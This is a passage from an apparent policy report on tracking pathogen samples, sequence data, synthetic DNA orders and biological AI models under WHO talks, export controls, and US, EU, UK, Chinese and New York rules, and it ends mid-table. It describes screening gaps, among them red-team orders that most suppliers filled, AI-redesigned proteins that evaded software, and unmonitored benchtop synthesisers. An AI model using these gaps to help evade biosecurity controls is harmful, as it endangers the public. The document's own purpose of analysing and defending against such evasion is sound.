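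Two laboratories in the WHO network would need a binding agreement before one sent a sample to the other. The agreement would identify the sample and cover its intended use, the safety precautions and whether the recipient could pass it on. This resembles the American system for transferring select agents, in which both sender and recipient record each transfer.

Sequences would go into WHO-recognised databases, which would have to meet common standards on origin, transparency and onward sharing. Users would accept binding terms, perhaps through an electronic agreement. The records would show who contributed a sequence and on what terms someone obtained it, but not how many copies exist.

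An identifier is less secure on a sequence than on a vial because it is a line of text that a user can easily delete. Investigators could still match the sequence against the database, but a match would not prove where the user got it. In a fast-moving outbreak, laboratories in several countries may sequence almost identical viruses within days of each other, so a company could claim, perhaps truthfully, that its copy came from another of these laboratories.

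### Registered users or open databases

The main dispute over sequences is whether users must identify themselves. Developed countries have pressed for rapid and sometimes anonymous access, and resisted making all users sign enforceable contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries reply that they would be giving up their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made from it. Their worry is understandable, since many of them waited months longer than rich countries for vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

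In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that blanket requirements from the earliest stages of research could slow science, burden small companies and drive users to sources outside the system. By July 2026 both sides accepted that there would be some kind of binding contract, but the African and European proposals still differed on whether users should have to register to access databases and whether they could download raw data.

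James Love, who directs the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that controlling access to pathogens and their data gives countries little leverage, because both are available elsewhere. He adds that tracking their use may be technically impractical. He proposes that governments instead enforce benefit sharing when a manufacturer applies to sell a vaccine or drug, because the company has to identify itself then and nobody needs to prove which sequence it used.

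His reasoning is persuasive for benefit sharing and fits the biodiversity treaty's experience. It also shows why these systems are poor models for arms control. A system that relies on sales licensing to reveal a vaccine company's hidden use of a sequence would miss someone making a weapon, who never applies for a licence.

### The talks after September 2026

The eighth round of talks on the annex took place from 14 to 18 September 2026. WHO announced that states had made progress (*Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, 2026). The Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries, gave a more detailed account. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) found delegates converging on a sequence of steps in which a country that detects a pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO,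 and make samples and sequences available through authorised bodies, with permanent identifiers attached to both.

Countries had not agreed to make any of this a legal obligation. Developed countries in particular wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk before telling anyone, because scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it poses no immediate danger to people.

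Delegates also disagreed about which pathogens the system would cover. They now expect to use a list, plus criteria for pathogens that are not on it. Most developed countries wanted the definition to say "including" these two groups, which would leave room for others, while many developing countries preferred "comprised of", which would limit coverage to the two. The negotiators of the 2001 draft protocol on biological weapons faced a similar choice.

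Discussions about databases were still at an early stage. Delegates asked WHO's secretariat for a paper on how it might recognise databases, and planned further informal talks in October.

A ninth round of negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement's pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex ended on 13 November without a finished text. WHO repeated its aim of having the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds, in January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

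### What a record of users can establish

The three large public databases of genetic sequences form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration. CETAF (2026), a network of European natural history collections, describes their data as free, open and unrestricted. Users can download a virus genome from them without giving a name.

GISAID, a database that opened in 2008 for influenza viruses, requires users to register their identity, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and agree not to pass it on to people outside the system. Many laboratories that were reluctant to publish openly have been willing to share on these terms, and during the COVID-19 pandemic GISAID became the main collection of SARS-CoV-2 genomes.

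Suppose a registered database has 400 users and its log shows that 12 of them downloaded a certain file. If the file later turns up with someone who had no right to it, investigators can start with those 12 names. With an anonymous database, they might have only some internet addresses, or nothing. The list of people approved to handle select agents helps investigators in much the same way as a register of database users.

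But the log can't show how many copies exist. Any of the 12 may have passed the file to a colleague, and one may have registered under a false name or had a password stolen. If the same sequence is also in an open database, the culprit may not be among the 400 users. Registration is therefore most useful for data that are unavailable elsewhere.

Tracking database use also has drawbacks for honest users. A company's searches may reveal which disease it is working on, so it has a legitimate reason to want anonymity. If the database blocks a scientist's account by mistake, the scientist loses access to data that colleagues can still use. Some GISAID users have complained of this.

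Someone must also run the database and keep the log. *What's wrong with using existing databases that are not accountable to Parties* (Third World Network, 2024) questions whether databases controlled by a few governments or private bodies should count as public. It calls for more accountability for the sake of benefit sharing. Accountability would matter more in arms control, because a log of everyone who had looked up dangerous pathogens would interest intelligence services, and few governments would want a rival to hold it.

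### Export licences for information

Export control is the one long-established system that covers sensitive information for security reasons. Governments that license exports of fermenters and dangerous organisms usually also control technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use export regulation, emailing controlled technology to someone outside the EU counts as an export, as does making it available online to people there. American rules go further and can treat showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export.

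A vaccine institute that wants to send a controlled production method to a partner abroad applies for a licence, stating what it will send, to whom and for what purpose. If officials approve, the licence and the institute's records show that a transfer took place. EU exporters must keep such records for at least five years.

Nobody can calculate a stock of sequence data from records of transfers. An institute that exports ten of its 100 vials has 90 left and the recipient has ten, but an institute that exports a file to ten partners still has the file, so there are at least 11 holders. There could be far more, because each partner can share copies, and transfers within a country usually need no export licence. A licence may forbid the recipient to pass the file on, but customs officers will not see a breach.

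The system also depends on exporters knowing the rules and choosing to apply for a licence, because customs officers may open a box of equipment at the border but can't see sequence data sent by encrypted email.

Both European and American export-control rules exempt public information, and both have exemptions for basic research. Requiring a licence for a genome that anyone can download would be futile, and hard to justify in a free society. But once someone lawfully publishes information, it is permanently exempt. Most known pathogen genomes are already public, so export licensing has little effect on them. Even for an unpublished genome, it may be debatable whether the sequence alone meets the definition of technology.

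The hardest cases arise just before publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending a revised paper on the spread of bird flu to the American journal *Science*, and he applied under protest and received it. His employer challenged the requirement, arguing that the work was basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving unresolved whether the work needed a licence. The government's position makes sense if publication is the last point at which it can decide whether to release the information, though it may look odd because the information would be exempt as soon as the journal printed it.

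### Open data and a controlled part of it

The case for keeping pathogen data open is strong. Chinese and Australian scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus online in January 2020, and laboratories around the world began designing tests and vaccines within days. *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information will support both science and biodiversity* (2022) uses this example to argue for free and open access. The example supports that argument well for the first genome, but less well for the millions that followed, since many scientists obtained those through GISAID, which requires users to register. Registration evidently didn't prevent rapid work on the virus.

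A better argument for openness is that nobody can predict which sequences will be useful, or to whom. Biologists learn a lot by comparing a new sequence with all those on record. *Harmonize rules for digital sequence information benefit-sharing across UN frameworks* (2024) warns that separate rules in different UN bodies could make databases harder to combine. Open data can also help arms control, because scientists in any country can compare the organism from an unexplained outbreak with known strains and test a government's account of where it came from.

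Opponents of open databases are mostly concerned with fairness, as in Ramakrishnan and Rao's *"Open" Databases Undermine Access and Benefit Sharing* (2023). That concern would justify registering sequence data from all kinds of organism, including harmless plants with commercial value. Security would justify restrictions on far less, because most sequence data pose no danger. Many of the genomes that might be dangerous are already public, so restricting access now would inconvenience researchers without removing existing copies.

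Only a small part of genetic sequence data might be worth controlling. This would mainly be unpublished data that help explain what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and perhaps the few unpublished genomes of eradicated viruses that scientists sequenced before destroying the samples. (Datasets for training AI models raise a similar question.) Researchers would apply for access, and a committee would check who they were and what they planned to do. American and European archives already handle much human genetic data this way, though they do it to protect privacy.

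The strongest form of control would let approved researchers analyse the data on a secure server without downloading them. This would partly restore the first condition for an inventory, because the file would stay in one place and staff could notice a large transfer out of the server. It would not stop a hacker or a dishonest administrator, and researchers could still take away what they had learned. But a register of users would be far more meaningful than a list of people who each already have a copy.

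Such an archive would have its own problems. Officials who mark certain data as dangerous also tell everyone which data to look for. A laboratory elsewhere might sequence the same organism from nature and publish the sequence the next week. During an outbreak, a ten-day wait for a committee to approve an application could do more harm than the restriction prevented, so data from current outbreaks should probably be exempt.

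One reason for caution with the few unpublished cases is that nobody can recall published data that turn out to be dangerous. If a committee restricts data that turn out to be harmless, it can release them a year later, although this delays some research.

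## Records at the point where sequences are made into DNA

Copying a sequence file leaves little trace, but anyone who wants to do harm with the file must first turn it into physical DNA or RNA. Most laboratories pay a company to do this, and the company knows who placed the order and what it made. Synthesis therefore meets one condition for an inventory that sequence files do not, which is that a second party sees each new item appear.

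A DNA synthesis company's record covers only what it delivered. The customer can then copy the DNA with routine laboratory methods without the company knowing. Synthesis is also only one way to make a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

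### What a company does with an order

In 2024 the American and British governments, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, each issued rules or guidance on checking orders for synthetic DNA. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) compared the four in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* and found them largely consistent. All four call for a basic check on every customer and a closer one when an order contains a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent.

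Suppose the vaccine institute orders one of its bacterium's genes to develop a diagnostic test. If the institute is a new customer, the company asks for a name, email address, phone number, delivery address and affiliation. Staff check the name against government watchlists and whether the addresses match the institution. These checks are limited because most countries have no sanctions list of their own, different people share names, and some researchers in sub-Saharan Africa use personal email addresses even though they work at well-established universities.

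Software then compares the order with known sequences. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 American rules classed a stretch as a concern if its closest match came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Without that exception the software would raise many false alarms, because dangerous bacteria share everyday genes with harmless relatives. Several screening tools now grade their matches by level of concern, but one tool's grades don't correspond to another's.

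The institute's gene produces a match, so an employee takes over. She asks who will use the gene and what for, and may ask for a video call or an identity document. Customers often write only "research purposes". A signature from the institute's biosafety officer is more useful because the company then doesn't have to judge the science itself, but some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Carter and colleagues cite research in which AI models with access to publication and sanctions databases matched the accuracy of human experts at about a tenth of the cost.

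The customer may also be a reseller, and then the manufacturer's record can name a firm that never uses the DNA. Under current guidance, resellers should identify the end user, but the guidance relies on them to disclose that they are resellers.

Finally, the company fills or refuses the order and files the record. Under the American policy of November 2026, suppliers must keep records for at least eight years and report concerns they cannot resolve. Screening services must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Central reporting matters because each company sees only its own orders and will not know that another has turned a buyer away unless someone passes the information on.

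### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. With one, the institute could make its gene without placing an order, and no outside company would have a record of it.

One approach is to build the check into the machine that makes the DNA. Under the new American policy, new machines must block any job that an approved screening service has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The requirement does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. 王 reports that the policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer buy-backs or trade-ins for these.

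Another approach is to register DNA synthesizers, the machines that make the DNA. A 2007 study of how to govern synthetic genomics, by Michele Garfinkel and colleagues, set out three options: owners could have to register their machines, hold a licence to own one, or hold a licence both to own one and to buy the chemicals it uses. A register works better for machines than for DNA because nobody can copy a machine in seconds, but it does not show what DNA each machine has made.

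Chemical purchases could provide a rough check on the machine's own log. If a laboratory buys 100 reagent cartridges in a year, its log accounts for 60 and ten remain on the shelf, the other 30 need an explanation. Cartridges can be counted this way because, unlike organisms, they do not multiply. The count would not show which sequences the laboratory had made, however, and failed runs and expired stock would explain many gaps. British guidance already extends customer checks to some of these chemicals, according to Carter and colleagues.

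Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. All three work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes DNA screening, and Alexanian also co-wrote the comparison of customer checks.

### American law after the order of May 2025

In 2010 the US health department published the world's first national guidance on screening DNA orders, which was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed it. President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. On 5 May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

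More than 400 days after the order, a Senate letter still included a question about whether a new version existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework initially set that threshold at 200. NIST will also test suppliers, which until now have mostly attested to their own compliance. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to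 five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites an estimate that the federal government funds 75 per cent of American life sciences research. The policy could cover a much smaller share of DNA orders, since pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

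A later president can also change the rules, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that the agency has a lot to do in a short time.

Only Congress can regulate the whole gene synthesis market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all providers to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bill, but neither has become law. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA.

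### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen, regardless of who funds the customer. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue. The proposal also covers benchtop machines.

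It is not yet law. Around mid-2026, the main proposal was still awaiting translation into all the EU's languages, and full negotiations between the institutions had not begun, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap*. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Until then, national rules differ. Since 2023, for instance, France has had a legal list that specifies some controls by sequence length and named gene.

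Britain published guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines. The science minister, Lord Vallance, described the guidance as voluntary in a parliamentary answer in February 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics*, 2026). By August, ministers were considering legislation, including the option of adding screening to existing laws, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001 already binds laboratories that handle genetic material related to the pathogens it lists.

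### Smallpox DNA and regulated genetic material

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, is the one virus whose DNA is subject to international limits. The World Health Organization (WHO) allows only the two smallpox repositories to hold more than 20 per cent of the variola genome, or about 37,000 of its roughly 186,000 letters. Other laboratories need WHO permission to obtain or make pieces longer than 500 letters, and nobody may put variola genes into related viruses without approval.

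The ceiling applies to everything a laboratory holds, not to each order. If one research group has pieces covering 12 per cent of the genome and another group in the same building has a different 10 per cent, each might think it complies, but together they exceed the ceiling. The laboratory therefore needs an inventory of which parts of the genome it has, not just a count of tubes.

WHO's limits are recommendations, and governments have to enforce them through their own laws. Suppliers have not always helped. Mehta and Hopkins recall that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA to a British journalist without adequate checks. The purchase was harmless, but it became one of the main examples used to argue for screening.

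American law treats some genetic material as if it were the pathogen or toxin itself. The select agent rules cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They also cover DNA or RNA that codes for the toxic form of a listed toxin, if cells or laboratory systems can make the toxin from it. A laboratory that holds such material must register and keep an inventory, even if it has never held the virus or toxin.

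Sequences of concern are a much wider category than select agents. The supplier may have to ask questions about the vaccine institute's single gene, but that doesn't make the gene a select agent. Carter and colleagues note that the boundary is not always clear. The export rules that 42 countries and the European Union follow are also unclear, because they control sequences that "endow or enhance pathogenicity" without specifying which sequences do. A supplier may therefore have a complete record of an order and still not know whether the order needed a licence.

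### Hazard lists that would inform an attacker

Screening DNA orders requires a list of hazards to check them against. The names of regulated pathogens are already public and reveal little, but a detailed list showing which sequences experts consider most dangerous, and why, could lead attackers to hazards they would not have found alone. Customers, like database users, also want privacy. A Euronews (2023) opinion piece called for encrypted orders, few false alarms and a list that experts can update immediately.

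SecureDNA, a screening system that some suppliers use, relies on a cryptographic method to compare an order with the hazard list without showing either side the other's data. Software converts each short stretch of the order into a number, and the operators do the same for the hazard list. They raise each hazard number to a secret power, called the key, and store only the results. The supplier must get its own numbers raised to the same power without learning the key or revealing the order to the servers that hold the key.

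A toy example, in which every result is the remainder after division by 23, shows how this is possible. Suppose a stretch of the order becomes the number 3, and the key is 4. The supplier picks a random number, 7, and uses it to disguise the 3:

3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2

It sends the 2 to two servers, which hold the key in separate parts, 1 and 3. Each server raises the 2 to its own part, and the supplier multiplies the answers:

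2¹ × 2³ = 2 × 8 = 16

The supplier then removes its disguise. With these numbers, raising to the power 8 reverses the earlier power of 7:

16⁸ leaves 12, and 3⁴ = 81 also leaves 12

The supplier now has its number raised to the power of the key. The servers received only a 2, which other stretches could also have produced with a different random choice, and the supplier never learned the 4. Another server checks for 12 in the stored hazard list. If it is there, the order matches. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can find the key by trial and error.

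The method protects the list in storage, but each answer reveals a little about its contents, so operators have to know who is asking and limit the number of queries. The list also has to include likely variants of each hazard, because the comparison finds only exact matches. Because few people can read the list, outside scientists may never notice if the operators have included something harmless or left out something dangerous.

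Secrecy also limits what the screening service can record. A service that never sees an order can't describe it to the FBI, so the supplier has to keep the readable copy and explain any match. SecureDNA has piloted certificates that attach a biosafety officer's approval to orders from researchers who regularly need flagged sequences. With a certificate, the supplier doesn't have to investigate each order afresh, and the record includes the name of a responsible person.

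### How well screening works

Screening can fail because a company doesn't do it, its software misses something, or its staff accept a poor explanation. Software tests measure only the second of these. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that existing programs missed some proteins that AI had redesigned, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study was done entirely on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, which is encouraging but also means that test results can go out of date within months.

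Tests of whole companies have been more discouraging. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, sent 38 suppliers orders that screening should have stopped, and 36 filled them. The result depends on what the researchers ordered and how they presented themselves, so it does not measure a real attacker's chance of success. But it suggests that a company's statement that it screens orders was poor evidence that it would notice a dangerous one. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an article in The Scientist from inside the industry, argues for mandatory participation as well as better technology.

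Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would recognise a dangerous order 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time.

A buyer who tried three suppliers, each with a 28 per cent chance of missing the order, might well succeed with one of them. But the chance that at least one would recognise the order is 1 − 0.28³, or about 98 per cent, if their failures are independent. They may not be, since suppliers often use similar software. Even so, refusals belong in a shared record, because a supplier that turns down an order without telling anyone protects only itself.

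### Government records and treaty partners

If investigators found an engineered organism after an unexplained outbreak, they could ask suppliers to check these records for customers who had ordered matching stretches of DNA in the past eight years. They would miss buyers who had used an older benchtop machine or a supplier that kept no records. Screening orders also helps a government meet its duty under Resolution 1540 to keep dangerous items away from terrorists.

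Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also worry that another party's government may be the customer. A state weapons programme could synthesise DNA on its own machines or tell a domestic supplier to leave an order out of its records. It might not need to do either, because a defence laboratory could order a sequence openly and lie only about the purpose.

Foreign suppliers' records are better evidence than domestic ones because the suspected government does not control them, as with the trade data on Iraq. They are most informative about countries that import their DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of DNA purchases worldwide, and they expect foreign suppliers to adopt American standards to keep those customers. That would spread screening without a treaty, but it would not give other governments access to the records. China has no national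 screening policy, although its largest suppliers follow the industry's protocol. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between China and the United States can keep the two countries from sharing information about suspicious orders.

Few states would open their files, because of the same concerns about commercial and military secrets that made visits contentious in 2001. A government could more easily report how many suppliers and machines it has registered and how many orders its suppliers refused. It could also let foreign experts place test orders and publish the national result. Naming the companies that failed the tests would conflict with another of Monrad and colleagues' aims, keeping attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

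Such tests would show whether a country's controls work on private buyers, but not whether its government is honest. Encrypted comparison might help a little with the second question. Inspectors with a sequence from a suspicious outbreak could check it against a supplier's past orders without revealing the sequence or seeing the other orders. If they found a match, they would know whom to question. Otherwise, they would still have to ask whether the supplier had recorded every order, because the comparison cannot detect missing records.

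## Declaring and registering AI models and biological datasets

The developer of a biological AI model can deliver it as a file, whereas a company that makes DNA has to ship a physical product. These models learn patterns from DNA, proteins or other biological data, and use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Evo 2, a large model of DNA from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At two bytes each, the weights take up 80 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

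*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models can't recognize what a user intends, so they can't refuse dangerous requests as chatbots often do. Their safety therefore depends mostly on outside controls, such as limits on access. A government that wants such controls first has to know which models exist and who has them.

### What a developer could declare

Suppose the vaccine institute trains a model on bacterial genomes to help it choose targets for vaccines. It could declare six different things.

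| Subject of the declaration | Who knows the facts | How an outsider could check | What happens to the record when someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The institute | Company records and scientific papers | It stays true but omits the new holder |
| Training run | The institute and any company that rented it chips | Bills, logs and records of chip use | It stays true, because it describes a past event |
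| Dataset | The institute and whoever supplied the data | Comparing the files with the declaration and repeating part of the training | Nothing, but people can copy the data too |
| Model | The institute and anyone who has tested it | Running tests on it | It stays true of the original, but not of a modified copy |
| Set of copies | The institute, for copies it made itself | Searching the computers it names | It becomes incomplete at once |
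| Chips | The owner, the manufacturer and the data centre | Serial numbers, visits and electricity use | Nothing, but the copy can run on someone else's chips |

A list of copies is the closest equivalent to a laboratory's inventory of vials, and it is the hardest of the six to check. The institute may honestly list three copies, on its server, its backup and a partner's computer, without knowing that a technician has taken a fourth. The list would be correct but incomplete. Governments have mostly asked for the other facts, which are easier to establish but less useful for determining who can use the model.

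### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. They had to disclose current and planned training, the results of safety tests, "the ownership and possession of the model weights", and the measures protecting those weights (Federal Register, 2023). Until official guidance on testing appeared, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain.

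A model was reportable if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Engineers often estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of units of training data, and then by six. If the institute's model had 10 billion weights and it trained on 2 trillion letters of DNA, the estimate would be:

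6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³

The institute would have had to report this model. If the model had been trained on 1.5 trillion letters, its training compute would have been 9 × 10²² operations, and the institute would not have had to report it. The 2001 draft protocol would have drawn a similar line between laboratories just above and just below 100 square metres.

A threshold based on computing power is useful only if it separates risky models from the rest, which it may not do in biology. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that computing power strongly predicts what a chatbot can do, but that nobody knows how well it predicts the abilities of biological tools. The research group Epoch AI found that biological models seem to depend more on good data. The training runs it had estimates for used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations, so a specialised tool could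 fall far below the threshold and still be among the more worrying.

The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report the clusters' location and capacity. This would have revealed little about the training of biological models. A cluster with 1 per cent of that capacity, running at 40 per cent efficiency, could train a model to the biological threshold in about three days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster.

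Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that both thresholds were interim figures, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The requirement to report who possessed the weights was the closest the United States had come to asking for a list of holders, but nobody found out how accurately developers would have reported this.

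### Europe, China and New York

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", a category that includes biological risks (Peppin, 2025). The Commission can add other models on its own initiative and must publish a list of those it has classified.

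The duty has applied since August 2025, but it would not cover the institute, whose model used about one eightieth of the computing power in question. More fundamentally, a general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, so a tool that only analyses DNA probably doesn't qualify, whatever its size.

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of certain algorithms with its internet regulator if they are used in services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must supply its name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching a service. Rules from 2023 extended the duty to generative AI offered to the public. The register lists services, so two companies that build chatbots on the same downloaded model can each have an entry. A biological model that a laboratory uses only for its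 own research would not normally be registered.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model must register if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The state has already opened an online registration portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

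Registration covers the company rather than its models. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer files a statement with its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The state publishes a list of registered developers without the contact details. A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is unlikely to matter much to a company with revenues above $500 million.

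The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers that violate these requirements or make false statements about the risks face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

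All developers above the computing threshold must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 72 hours. These include theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, but only if this results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft and knew of no victims would apparently not have to report it. American laboratories, by contrast, must report a missing vial of a select agent immediately, even if they later find it. The laboratory rule seems better, since a warning is most useful before anyone has been hurt.

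The law exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. That is reasonable for most university research, but universities also produce most biological models.

### What surveys of biological tools have found

No government has a full register of biological AI models, so the best information comes from researchers who search for them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes the largest survey, which Sentinel Bio commissioned. The team searched three databases of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidate papers. AI models screened the abstracts, then the full texts, and extracted details from the papers that remained. The resulting list has 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. People fully reviewed the 72 most notable and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

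Developers had published the weights of about 23 per cent of the models. They had more often published the code needed to run the model (58 per cent) or the training data (46 per cent), from which others could sometimes rebuild it. Only 3.8 per cent of the models were available solely through a programming interface, which lets people use a model without receiving a copy.

Only 3.2 per cent of the models had any documented safeguard, such as filtering dangerous outputs, restricting access or leaving certain pathogens out of the training data. More than half of the models with safeguards were among the largest general-purpose language models, 95 per cent of which had them. Of all the other models, 1.4 per cent, or about 17, had safeguards. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked, and warned that users can sometimes undo them when a model's weights are public.

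These figures describe published research but miss much of what companies do. Epoch AI had little information on models that drug companies keep to themselves, and left out papers that it would have had to buy individually. A developer may also have a safeguard that its paper doesn't mention. Many of the 96.8 per cent of models without a reported safeguard probably don't need one, because the list includes tools for designing ordinary drugs.

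*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov), an earlier survey by the same organisation, similarly found that fewer than 3 per cent of the more than 360 models it counted had safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of 3 per cent of 375 tools, but this appears to come from the same survey and so is probably not separate evidence.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each of the 57 on its potential for misuse and on its maturity and availability. Thirteen received the highest rating, "Red", and 15 the middle one, "Amber", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

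Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. This is worrying, but the scoring method partly explains it. Availability counted towards the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable private one. The researchers chose the 57 tools for their abilities and variety, so the percentages don't describe biological AI as a whole.

RAND is now developing an observatory that would look for new tools continuously and eventually search the web automatically. As with the public map of maximum-containment laboratories, outsiders compile the list and developers don't have to declare anything. It could expose gaps in an official register, but only for tools that somebody has written about. RAND plans to publish summaries and reserve the details for trusted governments. Epoch AI similarly removes information on safeguards from its public database. Both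 precautions make sense for the same reason that DNA screening services keep their detailed hazard lists secret.

Epoch AI found that developers had made 253 of the models in its survey by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. Fifty-eight of these started from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A register would need a rule for when a modified model counts as new, so that the register doesn't fill with trivial entries or let a harmless model's entry cover a version with very different abilities.

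### Grading biological data by risk

If data limit what biological models can do, governments could control the most dangerous data instead of the models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

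| Level | Data it would cover | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | How certain animal viruses behave, for example which species they can infect | Confirmed identity, with hardware keys and hidden marks in the data |
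| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, on secure computers |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening of users beforehand, with the strictest monitoring |

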